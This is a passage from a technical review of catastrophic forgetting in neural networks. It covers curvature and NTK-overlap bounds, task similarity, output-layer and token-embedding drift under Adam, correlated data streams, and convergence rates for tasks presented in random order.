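For a well-trained network, the gradient of the old loss is close to zero, so most of the increase in that loss comes from the curvature term, at least while the weights stay close to their old values. *PLATE* (2026), a paper on adapting pretrained models, makes this point, and Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2020) use it in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* to derive an upper bound on forgetting. If the weights change by $\Delta$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the curvature in the sharpest direction, the old loss can't rise by more than about $\tfrac12\lambda_{\max}\|\Delta\|^2$. This is why researchers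 hope flat minima will reduce forgetting.

The limit is loose, however, because it assumes that the whole update goes in the sharpest direction. In the two-weight example, it allows a rise of 0.25 over the whole run, twice the actual rise. Bell and Lawrence (2021), in *Behavioral Experiments for Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting*, argue that the curvature of the old loss can't by itself determine how much a network forgets, since forgetting varies a great deal with the choice of second task. They suggest also looking at the first gradient of the new task.

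The angle between the gradients for the old and new tasks is an imperfect predictor of forgetting. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) tested it on networks of resistors instead of neurons, with a second task that ranged from identical to the first to its exact reverse. As the second task moved towards the reverse, the gradients became increasingly opposed and forgetting increased. Between those extremes, the angle varied a lot, partly because one of the gradients can be nearly zero close to a compromise between the tasks. The paper therefore treats the angle as a local sign of conflict and not as a full theory of forgetting. The same problem affects any network that has just finished learning the old task, because its gradient on that task is nearly zero and the direction of such a small gradient means little.

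### Overlap between tasks

A more stable measure looks at outputs instead of losses. Take a network with a single output $f$. One SGD step on a new example $b$ changes the output for an old example $a$ by about

$$-\eta\;k(a,b)\;\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f(b)}, \qquad k(a,b) = \nabla f(a)\cdot\nabla f(b).$$

The last factor depends on the network's error on $b$. The other factor, $k(a,b)$, measures how much the outputs for $a$ and $b$ depend on the same weights in the same way. If $k(a,b)$ is zero, learning $b$ does not change the output for $a$, however large the error on $b$ was.

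Researchers call $k$ the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. It changes during training in most networks, but hardly changes in extremely wide networks with suitable starting weights. Those networks behave like linear models, and their forgetting has an exact formula.

Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, derive this formula. They measure forgetting as the sum of the squared changes in the network's outputs on old examples. For a single new task it equals

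$$\big\|\,U_{\text{old}}\,\Sigma_{\text{old}}\;O\;M\,r\,\big\|^2, \qquad O = V_{\text{old}}^\top V_{\text{new}}.$$

From right to left, $r$ is the vector of the network's errors on the new task before training on it, and $M$ converts these errors into weight changes. The columns of $V_{\text{new}}$ and $V_{\text{old}}$ are the directions in weight space that affect the outputs on each task. The overlap matrix $O$ gives how much of the weight change lies in directions that affect the old outputs, and $\Sigma_{\text{old}}$ scales each part by how strongly those outputs respond to it. $U_{\text{old}}$ only rotates the result. With several new tasks, the changes in the old outputs add up before squaring, so a later task can undo damage from an earlier one.

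The singular values of $O$, which are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks its inputs, are the cosines of the angles between the two sets of directions. A cosine of 1 means the tasks share a direction, and a cosine of 0 means their directions are at right angles. In the two-weight example, the old task depends on the direction $(1,0)$ and the new one on $(1,1)$, so the angle is 45° and the cosine is about 0.71. When the new loss depends only on $w_2$, the cosine is 0 and the network forgets nothing.

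Doan and colleagues conclude that the risk of forgetting grows as tasks align. They trained networks on a sequence of 15 tasks, each using MNIST digits at a different rotation, and a lower top value of the overlap matrix went with a smaller drop in accuracy on the first task. Forgetting under plain SGD was 29.6 points on rotated digits and 14.9 points on digits with scrambled pixels, which have less structure in common. The theory assumes a constant kernel, but the kernel kept changing throughout the MNIST tasks, so the formula is only a rough guide to forgetting on the digits. The kernel settled after the first task only on Split CIFAR, a small set of photographs.

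In *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, Hidekel and Raviv (2026) used a closely related formula to predict how each old output would change before the network trained on the new task. They needed only the trained weights, some old inputs and the new data. On Split MNIST and a similar division of CIFAR-10 photographs, the predicted and actual changes had a cosine above 0.99, meaning they pointed in almost exactly the same direction. The prediction is exact if only the last layer is trained. Between one and six patterns of output change accounted for 50–90% of the forgetting. The derivation assumes a squared-error loss, and extending it to the loss that most classifiers use remains an open problem.

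### Similar, unrelated and opposed tasks

Overlap lets errors on the new task damage old learning, but the more alike two compatible tasks are, the fewer errors there are. More overlap therefore does not always mean more forgetting. If the new task is the same as the old one, the overlap is complete, but the errors $r$ are zero, so training does not change the network.

The two-weight example shows how these effects combine. Keep $(1,-1)$ as the solution to both tasks, but let the new loss depend on a direction at an angle $\varphi$ to the old one:

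$$\tfrac12\big(\cos\varphi\,(w_1-1) + \sin\varphi\,(w_2+1)\big)^2.$$

Training fully on this loss from $(1,0)$ leaves an old loss of $\tfrac18\sin^2(2\varphi)$. Forgetting is worst at 45°, halfway between identical (0°) and unrelated (90°), where the old loss is 0.125. The old loss is 0.015 at 10° and 80°, and 0 at 0° and 90°.

In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) analysed linear models with enough weights to solve every task at once. With two tasks, intermediate angles between them caused the most forgetting after a single pass. When training cycled through the tasks repeatedly, small angles caused the most. The example behaves the same way. Nearly parallel tasks do little damage, but repeated training repairs it very slowly. Five more rounds of relearning the old task and then the new one cut the loss on the old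 task from 0.125 to 0.0001 at 45°, but only from 0.015 to 0.011 at 10°.

Deep networks can show the same hump. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, found it through two experiments that seemed to contradict each other. In one, a network learned to tell apart two kinds of object, such as ships and trucks, and then trained on a second pair of classes. It forgot less if the second pair were also objects than if they were animals. In the other, the network first learned two animals and two objects together and then trained on two more objects. It forgot the old object classes more than the old animal classes, so similarity increased forgetting.

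Their explanation is that similarity depends on both the images and what the network has learned to distinguish. A network trained only on objects has not learned to represent animals differently, so it represents both second tasks as fairly similar to the first, and the less similar one does more harm. A network trained on both has learned to separate them, so training on new objects mostly damages what it learned about old objects.

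Ramasesh and colleagues support this with a simplified model in which only the last layer trains on the second task. They chose this design because the layers nearest the output changed most in their experiments. In this model, the old answers change only if the old and new images activate some of the same features. But overlap alone isn't enough to cause forgetting, since training longer on the same data doesn't cause it.

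To test the whole range of task similarity, the researchers blended the images and labels of the first task with those of a second, in varying proportions. Forgetting peaked at intermediate blends. But they had first trained the network with an extra "other" category of assorted images, so that it would represent unfamiliar images differently. The decline in forgetting for very dissimilar tasks may depend on this kind of training.

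Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2022), in *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting*, looked for the cause of forgetting in individual hidden units. They trained a small student network to imitate two fixed teacher networks, one after the other. Each teacher has one hidden unit. The student has two, plus a separate output layer for each teacher, so it could learn both teachers perfectly by using a different hidden unit for each.

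After the first teacher, one of the student's units was doing nearly all the work and the other was almost inactive. What happened next depended on how similar the teachers were:

- With identical teachers, the student reused the active unit, which ended up where it started.
- With unrelated teachers, it brought the inactive unit into use and the active one barely moved.
- With partly similar teachers, it did some of both. Adjusting the active unit helped with the second teacher, but it moved the unit away from what the first teacher required.

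The title of Lee and colleagues' paper refers to Abraham Maslow's remark that a person whose only tool is a hammer is tempted to treat everything as a nail. Gradient descent similarly reuses a unit from the old task, even when a spare one is available, because reuse quickly lowers the loss on the new task. Lee and colleagues trained a network on pictures of clothes and switched off one hidden unit at a time to see which ones mattered. The network relied mainly on one or two units for the first task, and it generally relied on those units more for the second task when the two tasks were more alike.

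Partly similar teachers remained the hardest case even when the old loss was added back by showing the student an example from the first teacher at every step. A student that restarted from random weights and learned from both teachers together did better. So the missing old loss explains only part of the difficulty with such tasks, and the weights left by the first task are also a poor starting point.

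*A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) also finds the hump in "unspecialized" networks, both when all the weights train and with LoRA, which trains only a small add-on to them. In specialised networks, however, forgetting fell as the tasks became more similar. This is hard to reconcile with Lee and colleagues' explanation, which starts from a specialised unit, unless the two papers define "specialised" differently. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) gives an account closer to the overlap matrix, in which tasks interfere most when they use the same features in misaligned ways, and least when they use separate features.

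*Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) reports experiments in which forgetting rose steadily, without a hump, as a later task included more classes that were absent from the first. Forgetting also rose steadily in the resistor networks.

These results may not conflict as much as they seem to, because "dissimilar" can mean either opposed or unrelated. The reversed resistor task is opposed to the first one. In the two-weight example, an opposed task uses the same direction as the old one but requires a different answer, $w_1 = 0$ instead of $w_1 = 1$, and it does more damage than any task in the compatible family above. New classes of photograph still share edges, textures and output units with the old ones, so swapping classes may never reach the point where tasks stop overlapping, and an experiment that covers only the first half of the hump will show a steady rise.

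### Training time, data and width

Unrelated tasks can interfere too, because real data are noisy and a limited sample of new data will overlap with the old data by chance. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar, 2026) calculates how large this effect can get in a network with one hidden layer of $m$ units, each of which squares its input. Every task has two classes, and each class consists of two clusters of points on opposite sides of the origin, so no flat boundary can separate the classes. The clusters of different tasks lie at right angles to each other.

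The network takes $T$ steps of gradient descent on each of $K$ tasks, with $n$ examples per task in $d$ dimensions. Up to logarithmic factors, the rise in the training loss on task $k$ by the end is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\eta T\sqrt{K-k}}{d}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{d\,\mathrm{polylog}(d)}\right) + \frac{(\eta T K)^2}{\sqrt{m}},$$

where $\mathrm{polylog}(d)$ is a power of the logarithm of $d$. The limit rises with longer training and more later tasks. More data in the later tasks shrinks the first fraction in the brackets and a wider network shrinks the last term, but neither affects the second fraction in the brackets. If $n$ grows like $d^2K$, $T$ like $d^2$ and $m$ like $d^8K^4$, the whole limit goes to zero as $d$ grows. Under these conditions plain gradient descent hardly forgets, although its objective still omits every old loss.

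It may seem odd that more new data should protect old learning. Taheri and colleagues also give a formula for general data, which makes the reason clearer. Apart from an error term that shrinks with width, the change in the output for an old input $x$ caused by one new task is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{v=1}^{n} y_v\,(x\cdot x_v)^2,$$

where $x_v$ are the new inputs and $y_v$ their labels, $+1$ or $-1$. Each new example pushes the old output up or down according to its label, by the square of its overlap with the old input. If the overlaps are accidental, the pushes in opposite directions cancel better in a larger sample. If the old input resembles one new class more than the other, they don't cancel however much data there is.

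In an experiment on MNIST digits where the first task had 50 examples, the first task's loss generally rose less when the second task had more examples. In a sequence of six cluster tasks, doubling the number of steps per task lowered the first task's loss right after it was learned but raised it by the end of the sequence. Widening the network from 100 to 1,000 units helped, but widening it further to 10,000 made almost no difference.

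*Formalizing Forgetting* reports the opposite effect, with larger samples causing more forgetting. It studies online learning, where the model normally sees each example once, so more data may also mean more updates, whereas Taheri and colleagues held the number of updates fixed.

The exact conditions are far from practical. For two tasks in ten dimensions, $d^8K^4$ is 1.6 billion hidden units, ignoring constants. The trends did appear in much smaller networks, however. The theory also requires training to stop early, before the weights have moved far. Ramasesh and colleagues instead trained their networks until they fitted the training data, and found that a roughly tenfold range of sizes made very little difference to forgetting.

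### Why new gradients find the sensitive directions

A trained network's loss on the old data usually curves sharply in a few directions and is nearly flat in a very large number of others. Suppose a network has a million weights, and the old loss has a curvature of 1 in 100 directions and 0 in the others. A random change of length 1 would raise the old loss by only about $\tfrac12\times100/1{,}000{,}000 = 0.00005$. If updates from new data were like random changes, they would cause little forgetting.

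Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, measured how far new updates differ from random ones. Their measure of alignment is

$$\alpha = \frac{P\;\Delta^\top H\,\Delta}{\mathrm{tr}(H)\,\|\Delta\|^2},$$

where $P$ is the number of weights and $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. A random change has an $\alpha$ of 1 on average. Near an old minimum, forgetting is then about $\tfrac12\,\alpha\,\|\Delta\|^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)/P$, which is $\alpha$ times the damage from a random change of the same length. In the two-weight example $\alpha$ is exactly 1. The example forgets a lot without any special alignment because half of its directions are sensitive.

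In real networks $\alpha$ was around a thousand. Nearly 10% of the first new update, by squared length, lay in the sharpest 0.06% of directions, whereas a random change would put only about 0.06% there. In the imaginary network above, an $\alpha$ of 1,000 would turn a rise of 0.00005 into a rise of 0.05. The pattern held for three types of image network moving from one group of CIFAR-100 classes to another. It also held when the old task was classifying photographs and the new one was judging whether sentences were positive or negative. Random changes of the same size as the updates caused negligible forgetting.

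Peng and colleagues compare new training to an adversarial attack, a small change chosen to do as much harm as possible. The new training doesn't target the old task, so something else must explain why its changes align with those that harm performance on the old task. They argue that this alignment comes from the weights, which are the only thing that passes from the old training to the new.

Their argument uses a deep linear network, whose output is $W_L\cdots W_2W_1x$, with one matrix per layer. The gradient for layer $i$ depends on the input after it passes through the layers below and the error after it passes back through the layers above. The curvature of the old loss in layer $i$ involves the same products of matrices. Training on the old task with weight decay, which steadily shrinks unneeded weights, leaves these matrices with a few strong directions and many weak ones. Gradients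 from any new data come through the same few strong directions that the old answers depend on.

A single layer has no other layers to pass through, so this effect requires at least two. For new data that are a random rotation of the old, the theory gives a lower limit on the alignment at the first step of roughly

$$\frac{P}{2\,d_x\,\mathrm{erank}\!\left(S^{\,2(1-1/L)}\right)},$$

where $d_x$ is the number of inputs, $S$ lists the strengths of the input–output relations in the old task, and $\mathrm{erank}$ counts roughly how many strengths are large enough to matter. With one layer the exponent is 0, so every strength becomes 1 and all of them count equally. With two layers it is 1, and in very deep networks it approaches 2. Two strengths of 10 and 1 therefore have a ratio of 1 to 1, 10 to 1 and nearly 100 to 1 respectively. Experiments on rotated digits showed the predicted jump in alignment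 between one layer and two.

This is probably the best available explanation of why forgetting is so severe, but it has several gaps. The theory covers only linear networks, randomly rotated data and the first step of new training. The measurements included networks with nonlinear units, but mostly covered the first 80 steps, and the curvature formula accounts for only part of the loss after that. Comparing the updates with random changes is also a weak test, because gradients from any data pass through the network's existing features and so wouldn't point in random directions anyway. The results from projection methods, which remove part of each update, are more convincing. In these experiments, they reduced both the alignment and the forgetting without much effect on the size of the updates or the average curvature.

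### Classes and tokens missing from the batches

The simplest case of damage occurs in the output layer. Doan and colleagues trained a plain network on Split MNIST, giving it the task along with each image, and it forgot only 2 points. Hidekel and Raviv trained a plain network on the same digits with a single output layer for all ten classes, and it forgot 99.6 points. The networks differed in other ways too, but the large gap is consistent with the problem described earlier, in which training on eights and nines raises the scores for those two digits on every image.

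A classifier usually turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the right class's probability. If $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$, the gradient of this loss with respect to that class's score is $p_c - 1$ if $c$ is the right class and $p_c$ if it isn't. Each step therefore raises the score of the right class and lowers all the others.

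In a minimal example, a classifier has one old class and one new class, and each class's score is a single adjustable number called a bias. Both biases start at zero, so each class has a probability of 0.50. The classifier then trains with a step size of 1 on batches that contain only the new class. The first gradient is 0.5 for the old bias and −0.5 for the new one, so the biases become −0.5 and 0.5, and the old class's probability falls to $1/(1+e) \approx 0.27$. The next step lowers the old bias by 0.27 and raises the new one by the same amount, and the probability falls to 0.18. Because the biases don't depend on the input, the old class's probability falls equally for every input, including examples of the old class.

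| Steps on the new class | Old bias | New bias | Probability of the old class | Loss on an old example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 2 | −0.77 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 1.73 |
| 3 | −0.95 | 0.95 | 0.13 | 2.03 |

The gradients for old and new examples point in opposite directions here, so every step that lowers the new loss raises the old one. The old class's probability never reaches zero, so each step reduces it further, and after 100 steps it is about 0.5%. If the batches contained equal numbers of both classes, the gradients would cancel when each class had a probability of 50%.

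In a full network, the score for class $c$ also includes the dot product of an output vector $w_c$ with the activity $h$ of the last hidden layer. When class $c$ is absent from the new data, the gradient for $w_c$ is $p_c h$. Each step moves $w_c$ away from the activity that the new data produce, and no example moves it back. This also lowers the score for class $c$ on old inputs, to the extent that their activity resembles that of the new ones.

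Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, found this process in language models. A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has an output vector, called its output embedding. When a model continues training on Korean text, many tokens common in English or computer code are almost never the right answer, so training keeps lowering their scores.

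In a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, each token absent from the new data has a tiny probability, so its gradient is tiny too. Under plain SGD its embedding would barely move. But language models usually train with Adam, an optimizer that divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the gradient's recent typical size plus a small constant $\epsilon$. If a gradient keeps the same sign, the average and the typical size are about equal, and the weight moves by nearly the full learning rate however small the gradient is. A steady gradient of $10^{-6}$ produces 99% of a full step with the default $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$, but only 1% with an $\epsilon$ of $10^{-4}$. The damage to the old tokens can therefore be very different even when the batch objective and its gradient are the same.

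Han, Song and Park trained six models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on Korean, freezing one group of weights at a time to find out where the forgetting happened. In five of the models, freezing the output-embedding weights with the smallest typical gradients cut forgetting by 31–51% without reducing what the models learned about Korean. Freezing the same number of weights between the input and output embeddings cut it by only 0.4–12.3%. The sixth and smallest model broke down at the learning rate that suited the others but showed the same pattern at a lower one.

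They also counted how much of the old text depends on tokens that appear fewer than 1,000 times in the new text. For one model with 410 million parameters, this share was 34% when the new text was mathematics, 56% for code and 63% for Korean, and the old loss rose by an average of 0.04, 0.08 and 0.66 respectively. Ranking the three kinds of text by this share gave the correct order of forgetting for all three models tested, but the share can't predict how much a particular model will forget.

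Raising $\epsilon$ to $10^{-4}$ for only the output embeddings removed 39.4% to 67.9% of the forgetting in seven models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. This change needs no old data and generally didn't slow the new learning. In the 410-million-parameter model, however, two of six runs kept little of the old performance and learned less Korean.

In the classifier with two biases, raising the old bias again after training would restore everything. The same kind of fix in the language models, undoing the shared drift of the absent tokens' embeddings after training, recovered less than 5% of the loss, apparently because other changes during training had compensated for the drift.

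The explanation also applies only when the new text lacks many of the old tokens. When the models trained on English instructions, whose vocabulary they had already learned well, freezing the output embeddings removed less than 3% of the forgetting in the two models with separate input and output embeddings. Freezing some of the layers in between removed 28–40%, but somewhat reduced the new learning. The same weights in those layers store old abilities and change to add new ones, so slowing their updates can protect the old abilities while making new ones harder to learn.

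## How the length of correlated stretches decides how much is lost

The third premise of the objective-mismatch account is that the current data do not represent the whole. That is true of almost every small batch, even in shuffled training. A random batch of ten MNIST digits has no zeros about 35% of the time, yet networks still learn zeros from shuffled digits. But ten random batches in a row will all lack zeros only about 3 times in 100,000, whereas the later blocks of Split MNIST contain no zeros at all. The premise therefore needs a time scale, because the damage depends on how long the data stay biased in one direction compared with how fast the weights change.

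### A running average

The simplest possible learner has one weight $w$ and moves it slightly towards each new number $x$:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(x - w).$$

This is SGD on the loss $\tfrac12(w-x)^2$. Each step multiplies the old value of $w$ by $1-\eta$, so after $n$ steps a fraction $(1-\eta)^n$ of the old value remains. With $\eta = 0.01$, that fraction is 0.90 after 10 steps, 0.37 after 100 and 0.007 after 500, so $w$ is roughly an average of the last $1/\eta = 100$ numbers.

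Now suppose the stream consists of zeros and ones in equal numbers. The best compromise is $w=0.5$, where the loss is 0.125 on both. In a random order, every single number is a poor sample, since none of them is 0.5. Yet $w$ typically stays within about 0.04 of 0.5, because the errors keep cancelling. If the zeros and ones come in alternating blocks, $w$ swings back and forth, and the size of the swing depends on the length of the blocks:

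| Numbers per block | Share of old information left after a block | $w$ at the end of a block of ones | Loss on the zeros at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.503 | 0.126 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.525 | 0.138 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.732 | 0.268 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.493 |

All four streams contain the same data in the same proportions, and every update uses a single number.

A lower learning rate reduces the forgetting caused by long blocks. With $\eta=0.001$, 61% of the old information survives 500 new steps, but the learner takes ten times as long to learn anything. SGD therefore needs a learning rate low enough that one block barely moves the weights, and a stream with enough blocks for these small movements to add up. If the zeros never come back, no learning rate can meet both conditions.

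A network learns at different speeds in different directions. If the new loss has a curvature of $\lambda$ in some direction and the learning rate is $\eta$, the share of the error left in that direction after $n$ steps is $(1-\eta\lambda)^n$. The weights move quickly where the new loss curves sharply and stay put where it is flat. In the two-weight example, the new loss has a curvature of 2 in the direction of training, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the error on the new task shrinks by 20% per step. After ten steps only 11% of it is left, so most of the damage to the old task has already happened, and another thousand steps would add little. If training instead alternates between the two tasks at every step, the old loss peaks at about 0.044 instead of 0.125 and then falls to zero.

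### Correlated data without clear blocks

Many streams are correlated but don't divide into clean blocks. The standard model for them is a Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next example depend only on the current one. Under mild conditions, such a chain settles into a long-run distribution. Its mixing time is the number of steps it takes to get close to that distribution from any starting point. "Close" usually means that the probability of any event differs from its long-run value by at most 0.25.

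*Least Squares Regression with Markovian Data* (2020) uses a Markov chain that repeats the current example with probability $1-\varepsilon$ at each step and otherwise jumps to a different one chosen at random. In the long run all the examples are equally common, but they appear in blocks that last $1/\varepsilon$ steps on average. The mixing time is at most a constant times this average block length. With ten examples and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the average block lasts 100 steps and the mixing time is 115.

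SGD can cope with this kind of correlation. *Finite-Time Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent under Markov Randomness* (Doan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) shows that SGD converges nearly as fast on data from a Markov chain as on independent data, slower only by a logarithmic factor that accounts for the mixing time. This holds even though the gradient at each step is biased, given the preceding data. Unbiased batches are sufficient for SGD to lower the true objective, but this result shows that they aren't necessary.

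The reason is the same as for the running average. *Adapting to Mixing Time in Stochastic Optimization with Markovian Data* (2022) bounds the gap between the true gradient and the average gradient over $N$ consecutive examples. The proof treats examples $K$ steps apart as nearly independent, which holds if the chain mixes within $K$ steps. For the first $K$ examples, which may still depend on the recent past, it uses only a crude bound. So the average becomes accurate once $N$ is much larger than the mixing time.

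These guarantees apply to streams that keep returning to the same situations, such as Mountain Car under a fixed driving rule. Reinforcement learning systems often weaken the correlations in such streams further with a replay buffer, which supplies stored examples in random order. The guarantees do not apply to a single pass through the blocks of Split MNIST, because the zeros never return after their block and the stream therefore has no mixing time in any useful sense.

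### Training on each task to convergence

At the other extreme, a network learns each task completely, however far the weights have to move. Evron and colleagues describe this case geometrically for linear models. If the model has more weights than a task needs, the task has many perfect solutions, which form a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent. Gradient descent on the squared error ends at the solution nearest to its starting point, so training on a task projects the weights onto that task's set of solutions.

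If $\theta^*$ is a setting that solves every task, the projection for task $t$ changes the weights as follows:

$$\theta_t - \theta^* = P_t\,(\theta_{t-1} - \theta^*),$$

where $P_t$ removes the part of the remaining error that affects task $t$. A projection never makes a vector longer. Training on a new task therefore never takes the weights further from the joint solution, even when it raises the loss on every earlier task.

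In the two-weight example, the solutions to the old task form the line $w_1=1$ and those to the new task form the line $w_1+w_2=0$. The lines cross at $(1,-1)$ at an angle of 45°. Each projection multiplies the distance to the crossing by $\cos 45° \approx 0.71$, which halves the squared distance. A round of both tasks consists of two projections, so it divides the squared distance by four, and the old loss fell by the same factor each round, from 0.125 to 0.031 and then to 0.008.

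Evron and colleagues show that when two tasks alternate, the squared distance to the joint solution after $k$ phases is at most $(\cos^2\varphi)^{k-1}$ times its starting value, where $\varphi$ is the smallest nonzero angle between the tasks. If $\varphi$ is tiny, the weights approach the joint solution extremely slowly. The losses still can't stay high, because the tasks' solution lines are nearly parallel and remain close together for a long way, so a point on one almost solves the other task. In the worst case over all angles, forgetting after $k$ phases is about $1/(2e(k-1))$.

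If no task returns, there is no such guarantee. Evron and colleagues construct long sequences of tasks that a single setting of the weights could solve. After training on one of these sequences, the model still gets almost everything wrong on the earlier tasks. This happens partly because each task closely resembles the one before it, so training moves the weights very little towards the joint solution. Most of the tasks are also nearly at right angles to the last one, so almost all of the remaining error in the weights shows up as error on those tasks.

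Suppose the solutions to each task form a line, all the lines pass through one point, and each line is turned 0.9° from the one before, so that after a hundred turns the last is at right angles to the first. Projecting the weights onto each new line leaves them at $\cos 0.9°$ times their previous distance from the shared point. After a hundred projections, 98.8% of the original distance remains, and all of it is error on the first task. If the learner had gone straight from the first line to the last, it would have landed on the shared point and solved both tasks. Slow drift can therefore do far more harm than an abrupt change. Hetherington and Seidenberg's gradual schedule for learning sums did preserve old learning, but it kept presenting old sums while introducing new ones.

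### Tasks in random order

In *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) treat whole tasks as single examples. For each task, they define a new loss equal to half the squared distance from the weights to the nearest solution. The gradient of this loss points away from that solution, and its length equals the distance to it. A single SGD step with a learning rate of 1 therefore lands on the solution, just as full training on the task would. If the tasks come in random order, the process is SGD on IID data, with each task taking the place of an example.

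This allowed them to use the theory of SGD to bound forgetting, which they measure as the average rise in loss on the tasks seen so far. Let $d$ be the number of weights, $T$ the number of tasks and $\bar r$ the average number of independent constraints that a task puts on the weights. If each of the $k$ phases picks a task at random, with repeats allowed, expected forgetting is at most of the order of

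$$\min\left(\frac{1}{k^{1/4}},\ \frac{\sqrt{d-\bar r}}{k},\ \frac{\sqrt{T\bar r}}{k}\right).$$

The first expression doesn't depend on the size of the model or the number of tasks. If the learner goes through all $T$ tasks once in a shuffled order, the upper limit on forgetting is of the order of $\min(1/T^{1/4},\ (d-\bar r)/T)$. Forgetting therefore approaches zero as the random sequence gets longer, even if no task is repeated.

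The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The model must be linear, some setting of the weights must solve every task exactly, training on each task must continue until the error is zero, and the task order must be uniformly random. Evron, Levinstein and colleagues point out that many popular benchmarks, including the scrambled-pixel versions of MNIST, use such a random order. On these benchmarks, a method may appear to prevent forgetting that the order would have reduced anyway, and slowly changing tasks might be a more demanding test.

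Later papers soon improved the rate. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2025) brought it to $1/\sqrt{k}$, and *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size* (2026) to $1/k^{3/4}$. Dereziński and Dong (2026), in *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm*, reached $1/k$, with a proof that ChatGPT Pro found by following a lead from Gemini Deep Think. Schliserman and Koren (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, then gave a simpler proof and an explicit limit on forgetting,

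$$\frac{10\,\|\theta_0-\theta^*\|^2}{k},$$

where they measure forgetting by half the squared distance to each task's solutions. The worst case is known to shrink no faster than $1/k$, so only the constant is left to improve. The difference between the rates is large. Ignoring constants, the limit reaches 0.01 after 100 million tasks at the original rate of $1/k^{1/4}$ and after 100 tasks at the final rate of $1/k$.

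Random order isn't always best. Sequential regression with one equation per task is the same procedure as the Kaczmarz method (1937), which solves a system of equations by projecting onto the solutions of one equation at a time. In *Tight Convergence Bounds for the Classical Kaczmarz Method*, Yu and Diakonikolas (2026) analyse the method with the equations in a fixed cycle. Their upper bound on the remaining error shrinks as the equations become less correlated. If all the equations are at right angles to each other, one cycle solves the system. With ten such equations, a cycle takes ten steps, while random draws would take about 29 on average to include every equation.

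A fixed cycle can also be much worse than a random order. In a simulation by Evron and colleagues with 128 tasks, chosen to be hard for a cycle, the random order forgot less. For a cycle of $T$ tasks, worst-case forgetting is at least of the order of $T^2/k$, which grows with the square of the number of tasks. Random order protects against an unlucky arrangement of similar neighbours, but some tasks go a long time without being trained on.

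Deep networks lack the general guarantee, as the two-task counterexample with four weights showed. In that example, each phase of training changes only two of the weights, but every joint solution requires a third weight to be at least 2, so no task order leads to a joint solution. However, *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* also shows that if a network with smooth units starts close enough to a joint solution, returning to the tasks, at random or in a cycle, brings its weights towards a joint solution exponentially fast. The paper suggests that large pretrained models may often start this close, since many already have a low loss on a new task before they train on it.

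### Hundreds of tasks with recurring classes

Lesort, Ostapenko and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions about Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether deep networks benefit when earlier data returns. They began with a sequence of two-class MNIST tasks, like Split MNIST, and repeated it. The network forgot earlier tasks on the first pass, as usual, but its accuracy on all ten digits rose over many repeats.

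For their main experiments they built much longer sequences, with 500 tasks for three sets of small greyscale images, including MNIST, and 1,000 tasks for three sets of colour photographs. Each task consisted of a few classes picked at random from a fixed set, and the network trained only on those classes. It had a single output layer for all the classes, and they tested it on all of them. With ten classes and two per task, a class came back every five tasks on average.

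The network appeared to keep nothing over the first few tasks, but over hundreds of tasks its accuracy on MNIST climbed until most versions matched a network trained on shuffled data. The amount it forgot during each task also shrank. Accuracy rose on the other five datasets too, and on CIFAR-10 it rose with several types of network.

In most of these experiments, Lesort and colleagues used plain SGD but masked the scores of any class absent from the batch, so training could not push those scores down. This prevents the output-layer damage described earlier. On the greyscale images, networks without masking, including those trained with Adam, could also accumulate knowledge, but they were more sensitive to the learning rate.

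How often a class returned made a large difference. Lesort and colleagues kept two classes per task and varied the total number of CIFAR-100 classes in the sequence. When classes came back more often than once in ten tasks, the network reached over half the accuracy of one trained on shuffled data. Rarer classes slowed the learning down. In another sequence, each class had its own frequency. These were the average accuracies over the last 100 of 1,000 tasks, for the narrowest network and for one 16 times as wide:

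| Share of tasks that include the class | Narrowest network | Widest network |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 10 | 41.4% | 45.9% |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 15.4% | 32.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Less than 1 in 1,000 | 0% | 0% |

Part of this accuracy comes from classes the network has just trained on. Lesort and colleagues compare their results with an imaginary network that gets 80% on the current classes and immediately forgets everything else. It would average 40% on a class that appears in half of all tasks, so the top row of the table is weak evidence of memory. For classes that appear in at most one task in ten, it would average 8% or less, so the 32% in the second row is much better evidence.

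On CIFAR-10, overall accuracy was highest at an intermediate number of training steps per task. With more steps, the network learned more about the current classes, but beyond a certain point it forgot more than it learned. The running average has the same trade-off, because an average that barely changes during each block retains the old data but reflects little of the new.

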